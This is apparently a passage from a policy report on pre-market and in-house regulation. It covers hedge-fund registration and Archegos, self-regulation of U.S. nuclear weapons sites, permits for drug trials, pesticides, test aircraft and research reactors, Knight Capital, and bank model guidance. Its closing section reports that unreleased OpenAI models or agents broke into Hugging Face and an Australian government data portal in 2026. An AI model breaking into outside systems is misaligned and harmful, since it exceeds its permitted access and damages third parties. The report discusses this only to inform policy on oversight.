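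### The 2004 rule and the Goldstein judgment

By 2004 the SEC had decided that it needed to know more about hedge funds. Their assets had grown by 260 per cent in five years to an estimated $870 billion, but no government agency collected exact figures. Pension funds and charities were investing in them, and the SEC had brought a growing number of fraud cases, with estimated losses of $1.1 billion. Its new rule required advisers to count each investor in a hedge fund as a client, which took most hedge fund managers well past the limit. The rule covered only funds that let investors withdraw within two years, so a manager could avoid it by locking up money for longer. The two SEC commissioners who voted against the rule agreed that the agency needed more information on hedge funds but objected to this way of getting it.

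Phillip Goldstein, who co-owned a firm that ran a hedge fund, challenged the rule in court. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in *Phillip Goldstein, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006). The judges reasoned that an adviser decides how the fund invests and does not tell each investor what to do with their own money. If the fund and its investors were all clients, the adviser would have conflicting duties. For example, if the fund were close to bankruptcy, the adviser would have to try to keep it solvent while telling each investor to get out. The SEC had treated the fund as the client in 1985 and could not show that the relationship between advisers and investors had changed since.

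The SEC called the usual fund structure a "legal artifice" for avoiding registration. The court answered that "form matters in this area of the law", because it determines whom the adviser owes duties to. The ruling differs from *Ralston Purina* because the two courts were interpreting different words. Whether an offer is public depends on its circumstances and the purpose of the law, whereas "client" describes a particular professional relationship. The growth of hedge funds did not make their investors clients, even if it was a good reason to regulate the funds. Cleary Gottlieb's *DC Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Requiring Hedge Fund Managers to Register* quotes the court's finding of "a disconnect between the factors the Commission cited and the rule it promulgated".

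The SEC did not take the case further. Like the FDA with laboratory-developed tests, it had tried to close a gap without new legislation, and its own earlier position had counted against it.

### Congress closes one gap and keeps another

Congress changed the law after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the fifteen-client exemption, effective 21 July 2011, according to the law firm Proskauer. The SEC's *Rules Implementing Amendments to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2011) put into effect Dodd-Frank's requirement that advisers to hedge funds and other private funds register. The SEC gave them until 30 March 2012 to do so.

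A narrower exemption replaced the old one. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, it applies to managers who advise only private funds and manage less than $150 million in the United States. The threshold is based on the amount of money managed, which is closer to what matters in a collapse than the number of clients. Exempt managers must also file a report, so the SEC at least knows who they are.

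Family offices had also relied on the fifteen-client exemption, as the SEC (2011) explained when it adopted a new rule for them that June. Without a new exemption, a family that set up an office to manage its own fortune might have had to register it. Under the rule, as Proskauer summarises it, an exempt office must advise only family clients about securities, be wholly owned by family clients and controlled by family members, and not present itself to the public as an adviser. Withers' *SEC Issues Greatly Expanded Definition of Family Office* reports that the final version exempted significantly more offices than the SEC had first proposed.

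None of the conditions concerns how much money an office manages or borrows. This makes sense in a law meant to protect clients from their advisers, because a family that controls the office can replace the people who run it. But that power does not protect the banks that lend to the office or other investors in the same shares.

### Archegos

Bill Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, settled an insider trading case for $44 million in 2012. He then turned it into Archegos, a family office for his own fortune. Because Archegos managed no outsiders' money, it did not have to register as an adviser. It built up very large positions in a few companies, mainly American media and Chinese technology firms. Caproasia's *Credit Suisse Report* (2021), an article on a wealth-management news site, gives Archegos's total exposure in March 2021 as $120 billion.

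Archegos took many of these positions through total return swaps. In a typical swap, the bank buys the shares and pays the client any gain in their price, while the client pays a fee and covers any loss. The client puts up only part of the shares' value as collateral. If it provides $10 million against $100 million of shares and they fall by 30 per cent, it owes the bank $30 million. If it cannot pay the $20 million that the collateral does not cover, the bank bears that loss.

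In late March several of the shares fell sharply. Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral and defaulted on 25 March. Unlike LTCM's trading partners in 1998, these banks lost the money. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) put Credit Suisse's loss at about $5.5 billion in its investigation for the bank's board. Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*.

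Credit Suisse had plenty of warning. The investigators concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous", according to Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021), which names seven units in the bank that were supposed to monitor such risks. Archegos repeatedly exceeded its limits, and the bank did not force it back under them. Days before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg. Senior managers did not know how large the exposure was until the collapse, Hetzner (2021) reports.

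The banks had a harder time seeing Archegos's total position because each knew its own trades but depended largely on what Archegos told it about the rest. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, after prosecutors argued that Archegos had misled banks about its holdings.

Regulators had some information, but not in a form that made the danger obvious. Large investors must report their shareholdings every quarter, but The Corporate Law Academy, a forum for law students, points out that these reports leave out swaps. The market therefore could not use them to see how much of a company's stock Archegos had bet on. Swap dealers do file quarterly risk reports with American regulators, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. The Paul, Weiss investigation did not discuss those reports, so it is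 unclear whether Credit Suisse's contained a warning that a regulator could have acted on.

Registration would have let the SEC inspect Archegos's records, but it would not have limited the firm's borrowing or guaranteed a timely inspection. Credit Suisse was a heavily regulated bank that ignored what it knew about its own exposure, so the family office exemption explains only part of the loss. Its larger effect was to keep outsiders from learning that several banks had financed the same bets. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2021 would have removed the exemption for the largest family offices, but Congress did not pass it.

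## What happened when nuclear weapons research was left to regulate itself?

In the United States, a company needs a licence from an outside regulator to run a nuclear power station, but the laboratories and factories that made the country's nuclear weapons have never needed one. The agency responsible for producing the weapons wrote most of the safety rules for these sites and checked whether its own contractors obeyed them, an arrangement known as self-regulation. The weapons plants were exempt from licensing because they worked for the government, much as Archegos was exempt from registration because it managed one family's money.

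Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and gave it a near monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors. In 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors under licence from the AEC, but it exempted from licensing any facility built or run "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". That exemption is still in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Private companies such as Union Carbide and Dow Chemical operated many of the weapons plants under contract to the AEC, so they needed no licence.

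By the early 1970s many people objected that the AEC both promoted and policed nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of private reactors, while the weapons complex went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977. This ended the conflict of interest for civilian power but not for weapons. By law, the NRC does license a few kinds of DOE facility, including new reactors operated to demonstrate their "suitability for commercial application", a phrase whose meaning became important in 2025.

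### Mercury at Y-12

In the early 1950s the United States was racing the Soviet Union to build hydrogen bombs and needed lithium-6, a light form of lithium that makes up less than a tenth of the natural metal. Lithium-6 passes into mercury slightly more readily than the heavier form, so workers at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, repeatedly ran mercury against a lithium solution, concentrating the lighter form a little each time. The process needed millions of pounds of mercury.

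The work was urgent and secret. *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013), a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, describes a "desperate need" for lithium-6 and a wish to hide from the Soviets how much the plant was making. *Why “25”? and Y-12 mercury losses*, also from Y-12, explains that such large purchases of mercury would have revealed the project. The AEC also had a practical argument for checking its own work, since few people outside the Commission and its contractors had both the knowledge and the security clearance to do it.

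The mercury flowed at high pressure through pumps, pipes, valves and seals, and often dripped or spilled. The Department of Energy (2019) estimates that 240,000 pounds (about 109 tonnes) went directly into a creek that rises at the plant and runs through the town. *The Risks at Oak Ridge*, an article in the magazine Southern Changes, reports that workers in the 1950s breathed mercury vapour at up to thirty times the health standard.

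The public learned the scale of the losses in May 1983, about twenty years after the lithium work ended. The state health department and a small newspaper, the *Appalachian Observer*, had requested the government's figures under freedom of information law, according to EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Mercury releases in Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. The declassified document put the mercury lost or unaccounted for at about 2.4 million pounds (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2012). Congress held a hearing in Oak Ridge that July, and a House committee reprimanded DOE in November. GAO's *Mercury Cleanup at Oak Ridge* gives DOE's current estimate as more than 700,000 pounds released to the environment and another 1.3 million unaccounted for.

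Self-regulation probably made less difference to the original spills than to how long the plant could keep them secret. Private factories also faced few federal rules in the 1950s, and many that used mercury to make chlorine let it run into rivers. But when scientists found mercury in fish in 1970, the federal government sued ten private companies over their discharges within months. People in Oak Ridge did not find out what had gone into their creek until 1983.

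### The 1984 judgment

Congress had passed a hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, in 1976. It applied to federal sites but excluded the main radioactive materials, and it did not apply where it was inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE maintained that this last provision exempted its weapons plants. In September 1983 an environmental group, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, sued over Y-12.

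A Justice Department opinion on the dispute listed what would count as a conflict, such as a waste rule that forced DOE to disclose classified nuclear data or prevented it from carrying out authorised work. In April 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that the waste law applied to Y-12. Complying with ordinary rules on storing and recording chemical waste did not reveal weapons designs, and the President could exempt a site under the statute if the country's paramount interest required it.

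DOE did not appeal, and it came to accept that the law applied at its other plants. EPA and state regulators could now require permits and records for chemical waste, inspect the sites and order clean-ups, but they could not regulate the radioactivity. When a drum held solvent mixed with plutonium, the state had authority over the solvent and DOE over the plutonium, and the two sides argued over this division in one clean-up agreement after another.

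### The safety board of 1988

No comparable outsider oversaw radiation safety. In its fifth-year report, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wrote that DOE and its predecessors had run the weapons complex for nearly half a century without independent external oversight. Congress created the board in 1988, after members grew worried about the ageing plants.

The board can send staff into a plant, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. It publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each one and give reasons for any rejection. If the board sees an imminent or severe danger, it also notifies the President. But it cannot shut a plant, fine anyone or make the Secretary accept a recommendation. Congress made the board an adviser rather than a regulator on national security grounds.

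That same year, Congress let DOE fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. This changed less than it might have, because DOE first had to reissue its existing safety requirements as enforceable rules. About a decade later it had done so in only two of eleven safety areas, according to summaries of GAO reports collected by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that follows the weapons laboratories. The University of California, which ran two of the main weapons laboratories, was exempt from the fines.

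### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear weapons from the early 1950s. Small pieces of plutonium catch fire easily, and serious fires broke out in 1957 and 1969. Drums of contaminated oil also leaked onto open ground, and the wind carried the soil away. After the second fire, independent scientists tested land outside the fence and discovered plutonium, just as outsiders discovered the contamination of the Cape Fear River by taking samples.

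On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and EPA raided the plant, a weapons factory that belonged to another part of the federal government. They were looking for breaches of hazardous waste and water law, and the 1984 judgment had made it much harder to argue that hazardous waste law did not apply. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The investigation did not support the most alarming allegation, that workers had secretly burned plutonium waste at night. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and they partly blamed a culture at DOE that had tolerated the violations.

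The plant stopped production in late 1989 and never resumed. DOE finished the main clean-up in 2005 at a cost of about $7 billion. The criminal case had relied on laws about chemical waste and water, although people living nearby mostly feared the plutonium.

### Fines against the government

Ohio had meanwhile sued DOE over a uranium plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, and wanted to fine it for past pollution. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. A state can fine the federal government only if Congress has clearly agreed, and neither the hazardous waste law nor the Clean Water Act said so clearly enough. Ohio could still take DOE to court over a violation it had caught, but the court could impose a fine only if DOE disobeyed the resulting order.

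Congress responded in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which exposed federal agencies to fines under the hazardous waste law. The act also required DOE to draw up plans for treating waste that was both hazardous and radioactive. Congress did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act, so the part of the ruling that covers that law still stands.

### The proposal for outside regulation

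In January 1995 DOE set up an advisory committee on whether outsiders should regulate its nuclear safety. The Department of Energy (1995) said the committee's 25 members represented federal, state, tribal, regulatory and industry interests. They recommended that an outside body regulate essentially all aspects of nuclear safety at DOE sites. The Secretary received the report in January 1996, according to a Department of Energy (1996) letter to the safety board. Despite agreement on the principle, one participant described a "considerable diversity of ideas as to fixes" in a letter in the files of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995).

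GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998) reports that DOE announced it would phase out self-regulation over ten years, beginning with legislation by 1998. DOE instead ran a pilot in which the NRC and the federal workplace safety agency simulated outside regulation at selected sites. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) describes how DOE and the NRC drew different conclusions about what such regulation would cost and whether it was worth having. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) reports that DOE's position was by then "neutral" and that officials wanted another study of the costs and benefits. Congress never passed the legislation.

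### The clean-up bill

DOE accounts for $538.6 billion of the federal government's $667.3 billion environmental liability for the 2025 financial year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). This is DOE's estimate of the cost of cleaning up and looking after its sites, down from $544.5 billion a year earlier.

The estimate is rough. It excludes the cost of cleaning up sites for which no feasible method exists, although it includes the cost of monitoring them, according to the Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026). The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) reports that the auditors could not get enough evidence to support parts of the estimate. The cost also depends heavily on the cleanup method. At Hanford, a former plutonium works in Washington State, mixing some of the less radioactive waste with a cement-like grout could save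 up to $210 billion, according to GAO.

The total does not measure the cost of self-regulation either. Making plutonium would have produced radioactive waste even under an outside regulator, and the liability also covers civilian nuclear research and buildings still in use. A regulator might have insisted on better tanks, better records and earlier repairs, which would have reduced the bill by an unknown amount.

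### Secrecy, speed and the case for self-regulation

There were real strategic reasons for self-regulation. In 1953 the United States did not know how far the Soviet Union had got with the hydrogen bomb, and Y-12 did produce a large stock of lithium-6. A public licensing hearing would have revealed the project, and even a confidential one might have delayed it. In a later review, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board argued against outside regulation of defence work, on the grounds that regulation commonly causes delays, which could harm national security. The board had an interest in the question, since a regulator might have replaced it, but it also knew the plants well. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems for similar reasons.

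These reasons justified less secrecy than the government practised. By the time the mercury figures came out, the Soviet Union had had hydrogen bombs for nearly thirty years, and the lithium programme had been over for twenty. Inspectors from another agency, with security clearances, could have measured the vapour in the buildings without publishing anything. The Army laboratory in the anthrax case had to follow CDC's rule on transfers, so a defence laboratory can evidently work under a civilian agency's rules.

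A law on nerve agent tests was a compromise. On 13 March 1968 an Air Force jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah. Within days about 6,000 sheep were dead or dying in valleys to the east, some more than 40 kilometres away. Dugway officials denied that they had been testing until a senator's office released a Pentagon document describing the spraying. The Army paid the ranchers but did not formally accept blame.

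In November 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical and biological agents. The Secretary of Defense must now determine that a test is necessary for national security, have the Surgeon General review the dangers to public health, and notify the leaders of both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand. The President can override the Surgeon General's recommendations. The test itself triggers these requirements, so they apply even though the Army sells nothing. They also inform a few outsiders without informing the public. The law has hardly been used, because the military stopped open-air tests of lethal agents at about the same time.

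### Private reactors under government authority

In May 2025 self-regulation began to spread to private companies. President Trump's executive order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025) required DOE to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

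The legal argument concerns the 1974 wording on commercial suitability. Under the order, testing an advanced reactor under DOE's auspices, without producing "commercial electric power", counts as research into whether the technology works at all. On that reading, the reactor does not demonstrate commercial suitability and needs no NRC licence, as long as DOE has sufficient control over it. In effect, the order adds a deployment trigger, because the need for a licence then depends largely on whether the reactor supplies commercial power.

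The companies design and pay for these reactors. A DOE official told them that the programme was "not a funding opportunity", and its main attraction is a faster review. The companies are also open about their commercial purpose. Oklo, for example, plans to use its test reactor to prepare for the power reactor it wants to build, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* argues that the President created the programme to get round the NRC's stricter rules. The programme's supporters reply that DOE's research authority is meant for prototypes, and that the NRC will still judge any reactor built for commercial use.

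DOE also rewrote the rules. Much of what it requires of its reactors is in internal directives called orders, which it can change without public comment. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that DOE had cut more than 750 pages from over a dozen orders, leaving about a third of the original length, and had shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. DOE replaced seven security directives, totalling more than 500 pages, with one of 23 pages. The new orders drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and raise the worker dose that triggers an accident investigation. An earlier order prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, but the new one says they "should be avoided".

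DOE told NPR that it had removed unnecessary burdens without jeopardising safety. Some critics of the secrecy partly agree. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office until 2024, thought the rule on keeping radiation doses low deserved another look but wanted the changes discussed in public. DOE published the orders about a month after NPR revealed them.

The programme met its deadline. According to the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026), reactors built by Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy reached criticality in June 2026, and one built by Aalo Atomics followed on 4 July. Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier, whereas Huff put the usual construction time for a research reactor at two years or more. Patel (2026) reported in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that Oklo's reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality in August,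 and the first on private land. In November DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation.

These results are good evidence that DOE's route is fast but weak evidence about its safety. The reactors have run for months at most, and Aalo's test was at zero power, which produces almost no heat and little radioactive waste, whereas the damage at Y-12 and Rocky Flats built up over decades. DOE is already reviewing a more ambitious machine, an Antares reactor that will generate electricity, according to Patel (2026) in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*.

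A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs must still apply to the NRC. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, the company may support its application with analyses and test data from the DOE programme. The NRC says it will evaluate safety independently, but some of its evidence will come from reactors that DOE approved under the shortened orders.

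## Where did rules reach in-house use, and how did they work?

A company that wants to run a research reactor outside the Department of Energy's programme needs a licence from the NRC, even if it will never sell electricity. Rules in several other fields also apply once someone handles, tests or operates something dangerous, whether or not anyone has bought it. Lawmakers can therefore regulate in-house use, though the results have been mixed.

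### Apollo Research's survey

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for precedents in seven fields: dangerous microbes and toxins, new chemicals, pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. They found that American agencies oversee much of what happens before a product reaches the market. Applicants usually have to show that a planned activity is safe, and the permit then limits what they may do. In a shorter summary, Stix and colleagues contrast these fields with AI, where they found no robust rules for systems that developers use in-house.

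The survey shows that safety law sometimes applies before a sale, but not how often. Its main account is limited to cases in which people can use a product before release and a regulator oversees that use, so it leaves out any field without a regulator. Medical devices are on the survey's list of seven, but its detailed accounts do not cover them, and therefore omit laboratory-developed tests.

They also read chemical law generously. They count the research exemption as a form of EPA oversight, although the maker assesses the risks itself and, as they concede in a footnote to the review, does not have to notify EPA.

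A firm needs EPA approval for test marketing, in which it supplies a new chemical to a limited number of customers to see how it sells. The firm must show that this will not present an unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum quantity and how many people will receive the chemical or be exposed to it. Because the permit covers distribution to customers, a firm that kept a compound for its own use would not apply for one.

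The survey's best example is the registration that American laboratories need before they possess a select agent. Permission to test drugs on people is at least as useful a precedent, because there is more evidence about how it works, but the survey does not describe it in detail.

### Drugs: permission before the first human dose

An American drug trial needs FDA's permission before anyone takes the drug. According to the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the rule covers any experiment that gives a drug to one or more people, apart from some studies of drugs already on sale. It applies to universities as well as companies, to drugs used only as research tools, and to trials that a company's own employees run. Tests in glassware or laboratory animals are exempt, so a company can study thousands of compounds this way without telling FDA.

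The organisation responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, sends FDA its plan, the protocol for each study, the results of animal tests and details of how it makes the drug. It must then wait 30 days. The trial may begin if FDA has not objected by then and an ethics committee has approved it.

FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold. It may do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks. FDA therefore does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous. It can also put a hold on a trial that has already started. The sponsor may not then recruit anyone else, and patients should normally stop taking the drug.

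FDA can put a hold into effect with a telephone call. While FDA was writing these rules in the 1980s, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. FDA replied that the process gave its reviewers little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. During a trial, the sponsor must report unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions within seven days if the drug may have caused them.

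FDA uses its power to refuse. Its drug centre received 1,410 first applications in the 2013 financial year and put 125 (8.9 per cent) on hold within the 30 days. Manufacturing and quality problems were the most common reason, and more than half of the held applications went ahead within a year. The share can be much higher for unusual products. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* reports that about a quarter of the 739 applications for plant-based drugs up to 2020 were initially held or withdrawn. Nobody can say how many injuries the holds prevented, because the trials did not go ahead as first proposed.

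FDA sees much less of a trial once it is under way. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, estimated in 2007 that FDA had inspected about 1 per cent of trial sites over six years. It had to base the estimate on a public registry because FDA could not say how many sites there were. Three-quarters of the inspections were of a type that generally covered completed trials, often to check the data. *Investigation raises concerns about poor FDA oversight of clinical trials* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reported a finding by the medical journal *The BMJ* that FDA had inspected nine of Pfizer's 153 trial sites before licensing its Covid-19 vaccine.

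The death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999 shows what can go wrong after FDA allows a trial. Gelsinger, who was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. FDA later alleged that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, which should have made them pause the study. The university paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims without admitting wrongdoing.

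FDA now says that the process is too slow. Its article *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) argues that sponsors submit more data than they need to because they fear a hold. It also says that the first phase of human trials can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. The 30-day review explains little of that difference. Preparing for the review takes longer, and the article also attributes the delay to ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and slow recruitment. In September, FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications, while FDA reviews each part as it arrives and still makes the final decision.

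### Pesticides and aircraft: permits that confine a test

A company must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it, and may need an experimental use permit to test it before registration. To apply for the permit, the company submits what it knows about the pesticide's toxicity and its effects on other plants, animals and the environment. EPA can refuse the permit, and if it grants one, it sets conditions for the test.

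Stix and colleagues write that testing cannot start without this permit, but EPA's regulations are less strict. Under them, EPA presumes that a company needs no permit to test a pesticide in a laboratory or greenhouse, or on up to ten acres of land (about four hectares), as long as the company is only studying the substance and, in general, nobody eats the treated crop. The company judges whether its test qualifies, much as a chemical firm does under the research exemption.

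EPA treats genetically modified microbes more cautiously. In 1985 it gave a Californian company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, a permit for an outdoor trial of modified bacteria meant to protect strawberries from frost. It then learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its building in Oakland. The company considered bacteria under the bark contained, but EPA disagreed, suspended the permit and fined the company. EPA was willing to enforce the rule against a test on a company's own premises, but it found out about the test only afterwards.

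For a new aircraft, the trigger is flight. A manufacturer can design and build a prototype without an experimental certificate, but needs one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before flying it. The manufacturer must tell the FAA the purpose, approximate number and location of the flights. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for any other information it needs to protect the public.

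The prototype does not have to meet the design standards for a finished airliner, because the flights test whether it can. The certificate instead restricts test flights to an agreed area, normally away from densely populated places, to limit who could be hurt. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in Roswell, New Mexico, killing all four crew. Nobody on the ground was hurt. Investigators found that Gulfstream had set the take-off speeds too low and had not properly investigated two earlier flights on which a wing had dropped unexpectedly. The certificate may have protected the public, but it did not ensure that Gulfstream learned from the earlier flights.

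### Research reactors: two licences and continuing inspection

The NRC reviews a research reactor twice. Before construction, the applicant must submit a preliminary safety analysis that covers the risks to the public. Before operation, it must submit a final analysis and a physical security plan. The NRC can refuse approval at either stage. It also tests the reactor's operators, inspects the site and requires reports of serious incidents.

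Stix and colleagues consider these requirements comparable to those for commercial reactors. The stages are similar, but under the Atomic Energy Act the NRC must impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors needed to protect the public and national security. The owner needs a commercial licence if more than half of a reactor's yearly cost goes on commercial activity other than research.

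In February 2021 this system failed to prevent an accident at a reactor in Maryland owned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency. Staff had not locked a fuel element in place after refuelling. When they restarted the reactor a month later, the element overheated and partly melted. The reactor shut down automatically when instruments detected radiation. Some workers were contaminated, but the estimated dose to the public was far below the legal limit.

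The NRC traced the accident to poor training and procedures and did not let the reactor restart until March 2023. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency's inspectors for missing problems with how NIST handled fuel. The licence had therefore not ensured good daily practice, but it gave an outside regulator the power to keep a government reactor closed for two years, whereas the weapons plants had no such regulator.

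### Modified microbes: the European risk classes

A European directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms, first adopted in 1990 and replaced in 2009, covers more laboratory work than any of these American permits. It applies when someone modifies a microbe, or grows, stores, transports or destroys a modified one in containment, regardless of who paid for the work or whether a product will follow.

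The user first assesses the risk to people and the environment and assigns the work to one of four classes. If the right class is in doubt, the user must normally apply the stricter protective measures. The user must notify the national authority before using any premises for this work for the first time. What happens next depends on the class:

| Class | Risk | What the user must do before starting |
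|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing more once the premises have been notified, but keep a record of the assessment |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority, then wait 45 days if the premises are new to this class of work |
| 3 | Moderate | Get written consent, which can take up to 90 days for new premises |
| 4 | High | Get written consent, as for class 3 |

National authorities must organise inspections and can suspend or end the work. Users must report accidents immediately, and an emergency plan must be in place before work begins if a leak could cause serious danger. A university can therefore modify harmless bacteria every day with little paperwork, while the authority concentrates on a small number of dangerous projects. The weak point is that users make the initial classification, and for class 1 work the authority may never look at it unless an inspector asks for the records.

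A 2007 leak in Britain shows why it matters who inspects a site. Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared a site. Because the virus was not genetically modified, the site worked under an animal-disease licence from the agriculture department. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through old, damaged drains. The institute, the company and the department had known that the drains needed work but had not settled who should pay.

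The department inspected the site and was also one of the institute's main customers, a conflict of interest like the one at the American weapons plants. An official review recommended handing inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator that already oversaw genetically modified microbes, and the government agreed.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers write much of their own trading software and have little reason to sell it. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to any broker that sends orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for itself. The broker must have controls that stop orders from leaving the firm if they would exceed a preset financial limit or appear to be mistakes. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. But the broker does not submit its software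 to the SEC or get outside approval before using it.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when it updated its order-routing program in July 2012. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth.

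When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server responded to the signal by running Power Peg. The function should have stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg, so it kept buying and selling. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost more than $460 million.

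In its first case under the rule, the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left the firm. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic system enforced it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

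Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, which had already forced the company to take $400 million from outside investors. Knight had both a strong financial reason and a legal duty to prevent the accident, and together they were not enough. The rule required the right kind of control, but no outsider had tested whether Knight had it.

### Bank models and the 2026 guidance

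Banks also rely on models they build themselves, for example to price loans or estimate how much a portfolio could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that models are wrong or misused. It applied to the models a bank used, whether built in-house or bought. Supervisors expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers check them. Banks did not generally need permission to use a model, but supervisors could criticise poor controls.

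The guidance did not prevent a failure at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, a unit with a huge position in credit derivatives adopted a new model for estimating its possible daily losses. The bank's reviewers approved the model, although staff ran it partly by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The new model roughly halved the unit's reported risk, just as the old one had shown the unit exceeding its limits. The position eventually lost more than $6 billion. The new model removed a warning that should have made managers cut the position, though it did not cause the losses on its own.

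On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third banking agency replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance still recommends inventories, independent challenge and checks before a model's first use. But it allows a bank with an urgent business need to start using a model before the checks are complete, if the bank monitors the model more closely or limits its use. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion of assets.

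Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for ignoring the new guidance. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices, so they may have to wait for a more serious problem. The guidance covers older statistical models but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to decide on suitable controls for them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

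### Common features and weak points

Each of these rules applies at a step an organisation must take to get any use from the technology, such as giving a drug to a patient, flying a prototype or sending an order to an exchange. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rule by not selling anything. Most of the triggers come at about the point where the work could hurt someone outside the laboratory, which leaves early research fairly free. The European directive applies earlier but limits the burden by requiring little for the safest work.

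The regimes differ more in who can refuse a project. FDA, EPA, the FAA and the NRC can stop one before it starts, and European authorities can do so for the riskier microbes. Under the market access rule and the bank guidance, the firm decides and a regulator may examine the decision later. Advance permission is formally stronger, but the regulator still relies mostly on what the applicant tells it and rarely monitors what happens next.

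In several of the failures, people inside the organisation already had warnings. The Pennsylvania researchers knew about the earlier side effects, Gulfstream had data from the two flights, and Knight's staff had the emails. A regulator's approval at the start did not make anyone act on those warnings. The NIST reactor's instruments shut it down without anyone having to notice a message. Knight was supposed to have an equivalent control for its trades, but had not built one that worked.

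## What do AI developers do with unreleased models, and what has gone wrong?

AI developers use new models for weeks or months before customers can, and use some that they never intend to sell. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that the company never meant to release carried out most of a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The month before, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government data portal. Neither break-in involved a customer using an OpenAI product.

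An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. Agents also take such actions during training, when they practise on many tasks. A model can therefore affect outside systems before its developer has finished making it.

### Testing, office work and AI research

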